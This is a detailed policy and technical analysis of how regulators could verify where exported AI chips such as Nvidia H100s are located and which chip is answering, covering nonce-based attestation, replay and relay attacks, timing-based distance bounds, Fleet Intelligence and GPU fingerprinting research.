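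Industry groups object more directly to a legal requirement. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the lobby group TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act's tracking provisions, which they called burdensome. They wanted a comprehensive review of technical feasibility first and warned that the bill could cost too much without achieving its goals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America. Opponents also argue that if foreign governments distrust tracked chips, their companies may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, according to the publication Transformer.

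The association's strongest point is that the method is untested. A method that works on a few GPUs might still produce many false alarms across hundreds of thousands of them, on all kinds of networks. The Action Fund replies that trade associations are asking for the impossible when they oppose deployment but also demand proof from deployment at global scale. A government could resolve this impasse by first requiring checks on a fraction of exported chips and publishing the rate of false alarms.

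"Potentially infeasible" is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays a November 2026 interview in which Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately acknowledged that the company could implement the act's location requirements. Foster said that the representatives "never put anything in writing," but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, so the account rests on the word of one lawmaker, who is also a cosponsor of the bill.

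Foster's account is still plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes an earlier statement by Nvidia that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop," and Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in. But even if the account is accurate, Nvidia's engineers could be sure that they can write the software without knowing how well it would work against an owner who wants to deceive it. The association may also have been thinking of the cost and the schedule.

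Nvidia's position has since changed. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia would also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Congress began questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over reports that advanced chips had reached China.

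Huang's public statements have moved in the same direction. In 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In October 2026 Nvidia still called diversion insignificant, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on December 3 Huang told senators he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. His written testimony for the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), described Fleet Intelligence as a means of detecting and preventing smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership with government.

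Attestation is now mandatory for these cloud companies, though their supplier requires it rather than the law. Nvidia and the Action Fund now differ fairly little in practice, since both want software that the owner controls and that doesn't affect the chip's performance. They still disagree about who must take part. Grunewald says that smuggling usually runs through shell companies or distributors in countries such as Malaysia, which relabel the chips, ship them on and disappear. A rule for neoclouds might never apply to such companies. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number is growing. For comparison, the Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

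It is also unclear how well Fleet Intelligence would work against a dishonest customer. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether it could prevent smuggling, Nvidia declined to answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny. A tool for honest owners can depend on the owner installing it on every machine and leaving it running, but a regulator needs to know what happens when the owner doesn't.

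Customers now seem less likely to refuse attestation than they once did. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that another layer of compliance might slow down business with customers who had already passed screening. But he also said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. One reseller is thin evidence, but it suggests that buyers may accept attestation when it comes with faster or more certain access to chips, as the Action Fund predicts.

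### Do not rest oversight on the chip's own word

Even a perfect location check might not show a regulator who controls a chip or what it is used for. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, would rather watch who acquires advanced chips and what they do with them, by vetting customers more carefully, supervising resellers, monitoring cloud services and working with allies to stop rerouting through permissive countries.

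The Singapore example has become more relevant since Hoefer wrote. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules to stop companies from evading export restrictions by remotely using data centers in third countries. Martin reports that exporters of advanced chips now need a license to ship them to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A chip can pass every location check while someone in China uses it over the internet. To enforce a rule on remote use, officials need to know who the cloud company's customers are, and that information is in contracts and payment records.

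Hoefer's technical objections are less convincing. He argues that operators could route location requests through proxies or disable them. A proxy defeats methods that infer location from an internet address, but it slows a timed reply, so it cannot by itself make a distant chip look close. Disabling replies would hide the chip's location, but it would also put the chip among the silent ones that Fist wants investigators to look at. Hoefer's complaint about false positives is stronger. In the invented example above, honest owners had 50 of the 60 silent chips, so most of the burden of answering questions would fall on them.

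Other evidence can show what a chip's attestation leaves out. Gloria Z, who is optimistic about attestation in general, would check it against electricity use, network traffic and random challenges. Training a model and running a finished one produce different patterns of power use and traffic. In one kind of random challenge, the auditor asks for a quick calculation with a model that the operator claims to have loaded. If the model isn't in the GPU's fast memory, the answer will come too late. An operator who wanted to cheat would have to fake all these signals consistently, which is harder than forging one report.

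These signals are coarse, however. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them at full load use about 700 kilowatts, not counting cooling. If an operator declared half of them idle while all were running, a meter on the building's power supply would probably reveal it. Work hidden on 1% of the chips would add only about 7 kilowatts, which could easily fall within ordinary variation. Gloria Z does not know how precise such monitoring can be, and says there is no settled way to limit undeclared computing tightly.

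Inspections have their own weaknesses, as the dummy-server indictment illustrates. A non-working replica could not have signed a nonce, so an inspector who asked each machine for a signed report would have caught the trick. Inspectors are also scarce, and BIS is badly short of resources, according to Transformer. A September 2026 publication from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, found that signed location replies were the most cost-effective option under the Chip Security Act. Bot Mutiny lists the alternatives as facility inspections and statements by companies. Rival states would first have to agree on an inspector, as Petrie and his co-authors point out.

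Few people on any side want to rely on attestation alone or inspection alone. The Action Fund accepts audits where a network check is impossible, and Nvidia combines its software with site visits. The sides disagree about how far to trust a signed report when nobody has visited the site.

### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions:

1. Can a distant verifier tell that an answer is new, and that it comes from the exported chip and not from another one somewhere else?
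2. How much of this have engineers made to work on GPUs that are already in use?
3. Can the keys in existing chips withstand an owner with money, time and physical access, or does that take new hardware?
4. How can a verifier know that a chip's firmware is acceptable, beyond the fact that the manufacturer signed it?
5. Could a manufacturer, or a government with power over it, produce false reports without anyone noticing?
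6. Are identity and location enough for the rule in question, or does the regulator also need to know who uses the chip and for what?
7. Do truthful answers from individual chips add up to a truthful picture of a whole data center?
8. Can an owner prove compliance without giving away business or military secrets?
9. How often will honest chips fail to answer, and what can a regulator reasonably do when one does?

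## Whether a report is recent and comes from the right chip

A valid signature shows which key signed a report, but not when. If each of the 1,000 exported H100s signed the same report every time, the data center could save one report from each chip on the day of delivery, sell the chips, and send the saved reports to the regulator every month. The signatures would be genuine and the measurements would match. Presenting old evidence as if it were new is called replay.

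The nonce in each request prevents the data center from replaying an old report. A saved report contains the wrong nonce, and a 32-byte number has far too many possible values for the data center to collect reports in advance. If a report contains the right nonce and has a valid signature, the chip must have signed it after the regulator generated the nonce.

However, the nonce dates only the signature. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may record a value when it starts and store it until a verifier asks. A GPU that has run for 60 days without a restart could sign 60-day-old measurements two seconds after a request. If the chip also reports how long it held a measurement before signing, the verifier can put an upper limit on the measurement's age:

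age of measurement ≤ time since the verifier sent the nonce + time between measuring and signing

The first term comes from the verifier's clock and the second from the chip's own counter. The clock and the counter don't have to show the same date, but the regulator has to trust the counter.

The verifier must also remember each nonce and decide how long to wait for an answer. Intel warns that when NVIDIA's verification service is slow, a nonce may expire before the request is complete. An honest data center could therefore fail a check because of a delay it didn't cause.

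### Timestamps and epoch identifiers

Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026) write in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* that attestation systems commonly use nonces to show that evidence is fresh. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces.

With timestamps, the chip puts the date and time into the report before signing it. Nobody has to send a request, so a chip could issue a report every hour over a link that carries data only outward. It could also date each claim separately. But the chip needs a clock that agrees with the verifier's and that the owner cannot change. An owner who could set the clock forward could collect reports now that are dated next year. Many protected environments have no clock of their own and rely on one outside, which in the export example is on the owner's server.

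With epoch identifiers, a distributor sends a new value to all chips and verifiers at regular intervals, say once a day. Each chip includes the latest value in its reports, and the verifier checks that the value is current. Only the distributor needs a clock. All 1,000 chips use the same value, so the verifier does not have to store a nonce for each. Some messages will arrive late, so the verifier should accept a few recent values as well as the newest. The values must also be unpredictable, or an owner could have the chips sign reports containing future values in advance.

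The distribution of identifiers is a weak point. Someone who can alter them could keep every participant in the same epoch indefinitely, and someone who can delay them could get a verifier to accept old evidence as current. Authenticating the identifiers prevents alteration, and a channel that detects gaps reveals missing ones, but Birkholz and colleagues say neither measure can stop delay. Delay should matter less if the regulator distributes the identifiers itself, because the regulator's own copy would never be late, and a data center that held back an identifier would only make its own reports look stale.

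| Method | Clock needed | Network needed | At a site without internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier's | A request in and a report out for every check | Someone carries nonces in and reports out |
| Timestamp | A trustworthy one in each chip, synchronized with the verifier's | Reports out only | Reports leave on any schedule |
| Epoch identifier | The distributor's | Regular identifiers in, reports out | Someone delivers one identifier per epoch for all the chips |

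Suppose a data center has no outside connection for security reasons. A courier could take in 1,000 nonces on Monday and bring the signed reports back on Wednesday. The regulator would know that each chip had signed its report during those two days, which is good enough for an annual count of chips.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a hybrid for devices whose clocks are tamper-proof but not synchronized. One exchange with a nonce establishes the difference between the chip's clock and the verifier's, and after that the chip can use timestamps. An inspector could carry out that exchange during a yearly visit so that reports between visits have usable dates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists real-time clocks among the components such oversight may need. If the owner cut the power, the clock would have to keep running or at least record that it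 had stopped.

### The gap between checks

Even a fresh report can become out of date immediately, since the owner can change the chip's state as soon as the chip signs the report. If checks come every Monday at noon, an owner could lend a chip to an unlicensed customer on Monday afternoon and have it back by Sunday without the checks detecting it.

Checks at random times remove this safe period. Suppose they arrive independently at an average rate of r per day. In a very short interval of length δ days, the chance of a check is about rδ, and the chance of no check is 1 − rδ. An absence of t days contains t/δ such intervals, so the chance that a chip escapes every check is (1 − rδ)^(t/δ). As the intervals shrink, this approaches

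chance of no check = exp(−rt)

If the regulator checks each chip once a week on average, r is 1/7 per day. A chip that is away for 14 days escapes detection with probability exp(−2), or about 14%. For a two-day loan, the probability is exp(−2/7), or about 75%. To catch 95% of two-day loans, the regulator would need to check each chip about 1.5 times a day on average.

A fixed weekly check would have been certain to catch the 14-day absence, which completely random checks can miss. The regulator could instead check at one random moment in each calendar week. Every absence of 14 days or more would then include a check, and the owner would still risk being caught during a shorter one.

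The formula assumes that a chip must answer at once. If the owner has w days to respond, a check in the last w days of an absence will not detect it, because the chip will be back in time to answer. The chance that the absence goes undetected rises to exp(−r(t − w)). With one day to respond, the two-day loan goes undetected 87% of the time.

These odds apply to a single chip. If the owner moves many, the regulator is much more likely to detect it by checking each chip at its own random times than by checking them all at once. For example, if the owner lends out 100 chips for two days, about 29 separately timed checks of those chips will fall within that period on average, and the chance that none will is negligible. If the regulator instead always checks all 1,000 chips at the same moment, the owner still has a 75% chance of escaping detection, however many chips are missing.

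The time each check takes should not much limit how often chips can be checked. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI, reports attesting an Intel-based protected virtual machine together with an H200 GPU 100 times. It took an average of 1.16 seconds from starting the request to receiving the verifier's result. At that speed, a data center could attest 1,000 chips one after another in about 20 minutes.

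Frequent checks help less with firmware. An owner could restart a chip with different firmware, use it, and restart it with the approved version before the next check. The new measurements would describe only the latest start. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also lists a counter that can only increase, which could record each restart. The counter would show how many times a chip had restarted since the last report, but not what it had run in between. A data center may have good reasons for restarting chips, so a restart alone would not show that the owner had changed the firmware.

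There is also an unavoidable gap before a chip's first check, because chips cannot respond during shipping and warehousing (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). A dishonest distributor can most easily relabel chips and send them elsewhere during this gap. An export license could set a deadline for each chip's first response.

### What formal analysis shows about SPDM

NVIDIA's GPUs receive nonces and return signed measurements through SPDM, so a flaw in that protocol could let an attacker replay an old report. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, 2026). When Cremers, Dax and Naska examined version 1.2.1 in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), the protocol's designers had published only a three-page threat analysis.

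The researchers translated the specification, almost 200 pages of prose, into rules for Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or finds a sequence of messages that breaks it. The simulated attacker could read, change, drop and insert any message on the network, but could not break the cryptography. Tamarin proved that when a verifier accepts measurements signed with an honest device's key, the holder of that key sent those measurements. The standard also allows unsigned measurements, which carry no such guarantee, so a regulator should refuse them.

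The analysis found several weak points in the design. When two devices use SPDM with a secret key shared in advance, the responding device may leave out its nonce. Protection against replay can then depend on a session number to which each side contributes only two bytes, which is too short. Requiring the nonce fixes this. In some places SPDM also allows counters instead of random numbers, but a device that loses its memory in a reset might repeat a value, so the counter has to survive resets.

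Because the full protocol was too large for Tamarin, the 2023 analysis treated its modes separately. Cremers, Dax and Naska modeled the main modes together, with 71 rules, in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), and this time authentication failed. An attacker with no secret keys could make a device believe it had authenticated a legitimate partner in the shared-key mode. The protocol's developers rated the flaw critical, at 9 out of 10. The standard and its reference software now require a device to check that an exchange ends in the mode in which it began. Tamarin proved that the corrected version provides authentication in every mode and protects the integrity of measurements.

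The flaw could make a device misidentify who was contacting it, but it did not affect the device's signature on measurements, so it would not by itself have let a data center forge a GPU's report. It does show that separate proofs for the parts of a protocol can miss a failure in the whole protocol. A regulator should ask which SPDM version a chip uses and whether its software includes the fix.

One of the weaknesses from 2023 was still present at the end of 2024, and it matters more for oversight. SPDM authenticates a device's key, but nothing in the protocol ensures that the key belongs to a particular piece of hardware. The proofs treat the public key as the device's identity. They also hold if someone forwards every message unchanged to a device in another country, because the holder of the key did sign the measurements.

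### A genuine answer from the wrong chip

In a relay, a device forwards a request to a different device and presents the answer as its own. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, named one form the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

Parno considered a user, Alice, who wants to know whether her PC is free of malicious software before typing in a secret. The PC has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Alice has a small trusted device that can send the PC a nonce. Malware on the PC forwards the nonce to another computer that the attacker controls, which also has a genuine TPM. The second TPM accurately reports that this computer is running approved software, and includes the right nonce. Its certificate is also valid, but shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, not which computer the TPM is in. Alice wrongly concludes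 that her PC is safe.

Parno wrote out Alice's reasoning in formal logic and derived the contradiction that the same computer was both trusted and untrusted. The mistake was to assume that a TPM is in a computer because the computer reports that it is. Parno's remedy was to rely instead on a direct hardware connection to the TPM or on a trusted person who can confirm which TPM the computer contains.

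Cutting the network connection isn't enough, because an attacker who physically possesses the second TPM might extract its key and give it to the malware, which could then answer without contacting anyone.

Unlike Alice with her computer, the regulator cannot see the exported chips or trust that nobody has physically tampered with them. The data center could answer the regulator's request with genuine H100s that it bought elsewhere, or forward the request to the exported chips, now running in another country. These two cases need different fixes.

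### Enrollment and binding

Enrollment, which means listing each exported chip's identity key before shipment, addresses the problem of the substitute H100s. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests a central registry that could also record each chip's buyer and intended location.

The list is only as reliable as the method of recording the keys. Parno suggested that manufacturers print a short form of the key on the computer's case, as a barcode or a string of characters, but warned that someone could replace or cover a barcode on a public machine. The relocated stickers in the dummy-server indictment show why a regulator should worry about labels. It would be safer for the exporter to send every chip a nonce before packing it and record the identity key behind the answer. Parno also considered having a third party certify which TPM is in a machine, but the third party would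 still need a way to find that out.

Enrollment rules out privacy techniques that let some TPMs prove they belong to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one is answering. Parno points out that this anonymity makes the cuckoo attack possible.

A verifier with a list of keys also cannot tell whether a report came from a chip or from someone who copied the chip's key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores a further safeguard, identifying a GPU by physical traits of its hardware instead of a stored key.

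The other fix is to bind the report to something else the verifier can check, such as an encrypted session. In SPDM's certificate-based key exchange, the device signs a record of the messages from which the two sides derive their encryption keys. An intermediary can pass these messages along but can't read the session that follows, because it never learns the keys. This solves most of the problem for a cloud customer, whose data will reach only the GPU that passed the check. It helps a regulator much less, because that GPU might be 3,000 kilometers from the licensed building.

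A verifier can also bind a report to the server that contains the device. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes checking that the attestation of a protected virtual machine matches a signed report from the host's TPM. A regulator could adapt this by recording which GPU is in which server when the data center installs them, and then asking for both reports. An owner who sold only the GPUs would have to forward requests between the servers and the GPUs' new location. However, the binding would remain valid if the owner moved whole servers. TPMs also offer weak protection against a hostile owner because, as Parno notes, they are specified to resist software attacks but not determined physical ones.

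Binding is still difficult for the manufacturer too. In their June 2026 talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson said that one of the challenges they had faced was binding separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution.

### How a fast reply limits distance

Neither enrollment nor binding shows where a chip is, but the speed of its reply can. A landmark server sends a nonce and starts a clock. The signal travels a distance d to the chip at speed v, the chip takes time s to produce its answer, and the answer travels back. The total round-trip time T is therefore at least 2d/v + s, which gives

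d ≤ v × (T − s) / 2

A cautious verifier that doesn't know s assumes it is zero, since this gives the largest possible distance:

radius = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels through ordinary optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within ½ × 0.010 × 200,000 = 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. Each further millisecond of delay, whatever its cause, adds 100 kilometers to this maximum distance.

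For example, a landmark in Singapore could time the reply from a chip that is supposed to be nearby. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers away, so a correctly signed reply within about 19 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and the whole Chinese mainland. It would not rule out neighboring Malaysia or show who controlled the chip.

The nonce is essential here, because an owner who could predict the request could obtain the chip's answer in advance and keep it on a server next to the landmark. Timestamps, epoch identifiers and nonces carried by courier to an offline site are therefore unsuitable for this purpose.

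An owner can easily make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but making it appear closer would require a reply faster than is physically possible. A chip in Shanghai cannot answer a request from Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away, in less than 38 milliseconds over fiber, no matter what software its owner runs. A slow reply could come from a distant chip, a busy network or a deliberate delay. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a deliberate delay would probably produce a very large range of possible locations, perhaps the entire globe, which could be a warning sign.

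The minimum possible delay depends on what kind of link the adversary can build. IAPS warns that private "dark" fiber can carry signals faster than a verifier would expect from the public internet, where congestion and indirect routes cause delays. This matters for methods that estimate distance from typical internet speeds, but it does not affect the bound above, which already assumes a perfectly straight cable with no congestion. However, radio signals and light in newer hollow fibers travel at close to 300,000 kilometers per second. Against an adversary who could build such a link, the regulator should allow 150 kilometers per millisecond, and the 10-millisecond reply would then give a radius of 1,500 kilometers.

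The device can also do the timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and then signs only a statement that it is in a permitted area. The regulator would have to trust the device's timing as well as its key. In either version, the measurement locates the key that produced the answer, so it locates the chip only if the key has never left the chip.

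### How long signing takes

The time a chip takes to sign could make the bound on its distance too loose to be useful. Parno rejected timing in 2008 because TPMs took half a second or more to perform identification operations, and light can circle the earth about four times in half a second. The speed of newer hardware varies widely.

| What was timed | Average time | Distance added at 100 km per ms |
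|---|---|---|
| A virtual TPM creating and signing a report | 4 ms | 400 km |
| AMD's security processor returning a signed report | under 7 ms | under 700 km |
| An Intel-based virtual machine and an H200, from request to verifier's result | 1,161 ms | about 116,000 km |
| A TPM on an Intel PC producing a signed report | 2,100 ms | 210,000 km |

The two fastest times come from *ExclaveFL* (2024), the third from *EnclaveX*, and the slowest from *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in computer games. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart along the surface, so a reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds does not rule out any location. The time an AMD processor takes to sign would still leave a useful bound on the chip's location, but the times from the other two hardware measurements would not.

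The H200 figure of 1,161 milliseconds is only an upper limit on the GPU's own signing time, because it also includes the Intel processor's report and the verifier's work. The GPU's signature could take 5 milliseconds or 500. There seems to be no published measurement of a GPU's signing time alone. NVIDIA could easily provide one, and a regulator should ask for it before deciding how many landmarks to build.

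A verifier that knows the signing time can subtract it, as the first formula allows. It should subtract only the shortest time any chip could achieve, because subtracting an average would make some chips look closer than they are. Variation then becomes the main problem. The standard deviation was 31 milliseconds for the H200 measurements, equivalent to 3,100 kilometers, and 110 milliseconds for the TPM on the Intel PC, equivalent to 11,000 kilometers.

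A better design would keep the slow signature out of the timed exchange. The chip and the landmark could first agree on a secret through a signed key exchange. The landmark would then send a nonce, and the chip would reply with a hash of the nonce and the secret, which takes far less time to compute than a signature. On NVIDIA's current GPUs, however, the chip normally shares such a secret with the driver on the host computer. An owner who controls the driver could learn the secret and answer from a server beside the landmark while the chip was somewhere else. To prevent this, only the landmark and a protected processor inside the GPU could know the secret, which would probably require new firmware.

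## What has been demonstrated on current GPUs

### The H100 location prototype

By July 2025, a small team of data-center security specialists had built a prototype that located an H100 by timing its replies to distant servers. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, described the work in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*. A few generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. According to Transformer, the distant servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centers, so the team could rent them.

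The prototype is good evidence that the method can run on an export-controlled chip, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls the prototype "rudimentary." None of these accounts gives the builders' names, the number of landmark servers, or the error in the measured location.

Supporters quote accuracy figures for the method in general, not for GPUs specifically. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50. These figures probably come from research on ordinary internet servers. An unsigned implementation outline based on the IAPS report cites one study with a median error of less than 100 kilometers (62 miles) in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another with similar precision in the United States using 450. The error could be larger for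 a GPU in a data center with an unusual network.

The accounts also don't make clear whether the H100's own key signed the timed reply. According to the outline, most AI accelerators can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor has to do it for them. Replies from the main processor alone would be fast but would locate only that processor. The outline would allow the main processor to relay messages the GPU has signed, but never to generate them or access the GPU's credentials. It notes that newer products with both processors in one unit reduce the problem, because the two can't be far apart.

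The outline describes a working service, which would need steps that a quick prototype can omit. In its design, landmarks begin by timing messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. Each landmark then times a chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, which is least affected by congestion. The servers convert that time to a maximum distance using a curve fitted to the landmarks' measurements of one another. The curve gives a smaller radius than the speed-of-light formula, but about 5% of the landmark pairs are farther apart than it allows, so a chip in its declared location could sometimes appear to be elsewhere. The service would flag a chip only after suspicious readings had persisted for hours or days.

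### What a location service would cost

IAPS's published cost estimates differ widely. In its summary of the 2024 report, IAPS says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its other estimate is at least $2.5 million a year for the landmark servers alone.

The gap probably comes from the number and price of the servers. At $25,000 a year each, $1 million would pay for only 10 servers for four years, with nothing left for firmware. The higher estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers, which is closer to the numbers in the accuracy studies. A government should use it for budgeting until a larger trial shows that fewer servers are enough. Even with that many servers, the cost spread over 100,000 GPUs would be only $25 to $125 per GPU each year.

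Renting landmarks, as the prototype's builders did, could reduce the cost. But the outline recommends data centers that connect directly to local internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay and so widen the radius. Near a border, the wider radius could outweigh the savings.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a much larger deployment than the prototype. The owner of the servers installs a small program, called an agent, on each one. The agent sends data about the machine to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the owner can view it. NVIDIA developed the service with early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, and has since made it generally available.

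The agent also requests a signed report from each supported GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail. These checks run daily or on demand. However, the GPU's signature covers only a small part of what the owner sees on screen.

| Data | Where it comes from | Signed by the GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of firmware and configuration | The GPU | Yes |
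| Power use, temperature, utilization and memory errors | The agent on the server | No |
| Condition of the network and the links between GPUs | The agent on the server | No |
| The site to which a server belongs | The server's enrollment | No |

The open-source agent can read data but not change the server's settings. This helps the owner trust NVIDIA, but it doesn't help anyone else trust the owner, who controls the server and could run an altered agent. An altered agent could not forge the GPU's signature, but nothing comparable protects the temperature or power readings.

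The integrity check also does not cover the H100s in the export example. NVIDIA's general availability announcement lists Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin as supported, but lists attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The 1,000 exported H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, would appear in the owner's inventory without a pass or fail result. The limitation is in Fleet Intelligence, since an H100 can sign a report that NVIDIA's other tools can check. It matters more now that NVIDIA wants foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence for export audits. To cover those companies' Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA will have to extend the check or collect signed reports another way.

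Owners can download a report that lists their GPUs and the current integrity status of each. Like the verifier's token, the report contains only the result of the check, so a regulator would still need the evidence behind it.

Less is known about how Fleet Intelligence finds a chip's location. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built the feature, which it had demonstrated privately but not yet released. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explained that the software measures delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. The feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips.

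Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* was more cautious, reporting that NVIDIA had not formally confirmed that the software could locate hardware. NVIDIA's statement to Tom's Hardware mentioned only the fleet's "health, integrity, and inventory." The announcement of general availability does not mention timing either. NVIDIA has since said that cloud companies will use the tool to verify where their chips are, so a location feature probably exists in some form. But none of these accounts gives an error in kilometers or explains whether the GPU signs the timed reply. Both facts are also missing for the H100 prototype.

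### Locating rented GPUs without NVIDIA's key

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested whether a customer who rents a GPU and has no access to signed reports can check whether the provider supplied the promised GPU model, kept the job on the same GPU, and put the machine in the promised place. They rented five GPUs from three generations and used ordinary programs and public network measurements for the tests.

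Researchers identified a GPU by timing reads from its memory. The time each of the GPU's many processing units takes to read from a given part of the memory depends partly on the unit's position on the chip. Timing every combination of processing unit and memory location produces a map of delays. Over six hours on a busy RTX 5090, the delays typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, in reads that took about 350 cycles.

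The maps also revealed the type of GPU. The older V100 had one uniform memory system. The H200's processing units fell into two groups of 66. The B200's fell into two groups of 74, because a B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together. Crossing between them added 30 cycles, more than 300 times the normal variation. A provider who billed for a B200 but supplied an H200 would therefore have trouble hiding the substitution from a customer who ran this test.

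To test location, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement probes with published positions. The probes timed replies from each rented machine, and Alpay and Alpay checked whether the timings were compatible with the claimed data center. They ran the same check on decoy sites, which were other cities that correct timings would rule out.

| Machine | Measurements used | Radius of the tightest bound | Distance from the claimed site | Decoys rejected |
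|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 probes | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 probes | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The tightest bound in the B200 result came from a probe that received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds. The result originally included 169 probes, but one reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered location. Alpay and Alpay concluded that the location was wrong and discarded the probe. A regulator using public probes would have to look for such errors, which an adversary could also introduce on purpose.

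A coarser test worked less well. A rented machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, timed replies from 30 distant landmarks, and the tightest bound had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. The test rejected places such as New York and Mumbai but accepted Reykjavik, more than 3,500 kilometers from Sofia. Alpay and Alpay ruled out Reykjavik with other evidence, including the identity of the network operator. The contrast with the B200 result suggests that accuracy depends heavily on having a landmark nearby.

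The main weakness of the B200 result is that the probes timed an open network port on the host, not the GPU, and the memory test ran separately. Alpay and Alpay argue that combining the two defeats a relay, because a GPU elsewhere would produce a different map. That would follow if the landmark timed the GPU calculating the map, but a full map takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for light in a fiber to travel 500,000 kilometers. As performed, the experiment located a host and identified a GPU but did not prove that they were in the same place.

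Alpay and Alpay present the method as suitable for cooperative hosts and weaker than confidential computing where that is available. An owner can switch off the machine or refuse to run the program. The method could still help a regulator investigate a cloud company, because the regulator could rent a GPU like any other customer and run the test without special permission. This would not cover chips that the company keeps for its own use.

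### Telling apart GPUs of the same model

Alpay and Alpay's identity test was easier than the one a regulator would need. It assigned every processing unit to the right GPU, but the two GPUs were an RTX 5090 with 170 processing units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so a verifier could have distinguished them by counting the units. For GPUs of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

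*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* reports the harder test, on 24 rented H200s. The GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it is the fingerprint. Tiny differences between chips affect this order. The verifier sends a random seed that determines which parts of the GPU take part and how long each one waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so an old fingerprint can't be replayed.

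The experiment ran each of two seeds 10 times on every GPU, for 480 runs in total. Eight runs per GPU and seed served as the registered fingerprints, and the other two simulated later checks. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When the verifier used the better match of two runs, it was right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

These are good results for so few chips, but a registry of 1,000 would create many more chances to mistake one chip for another, and each check would probably need more runs. The study also did not establish whether a fingerprint survives years of use, shipping or large temperature changes, because the GPUs were in service at cloud providers and went through none of these between registration and checking.

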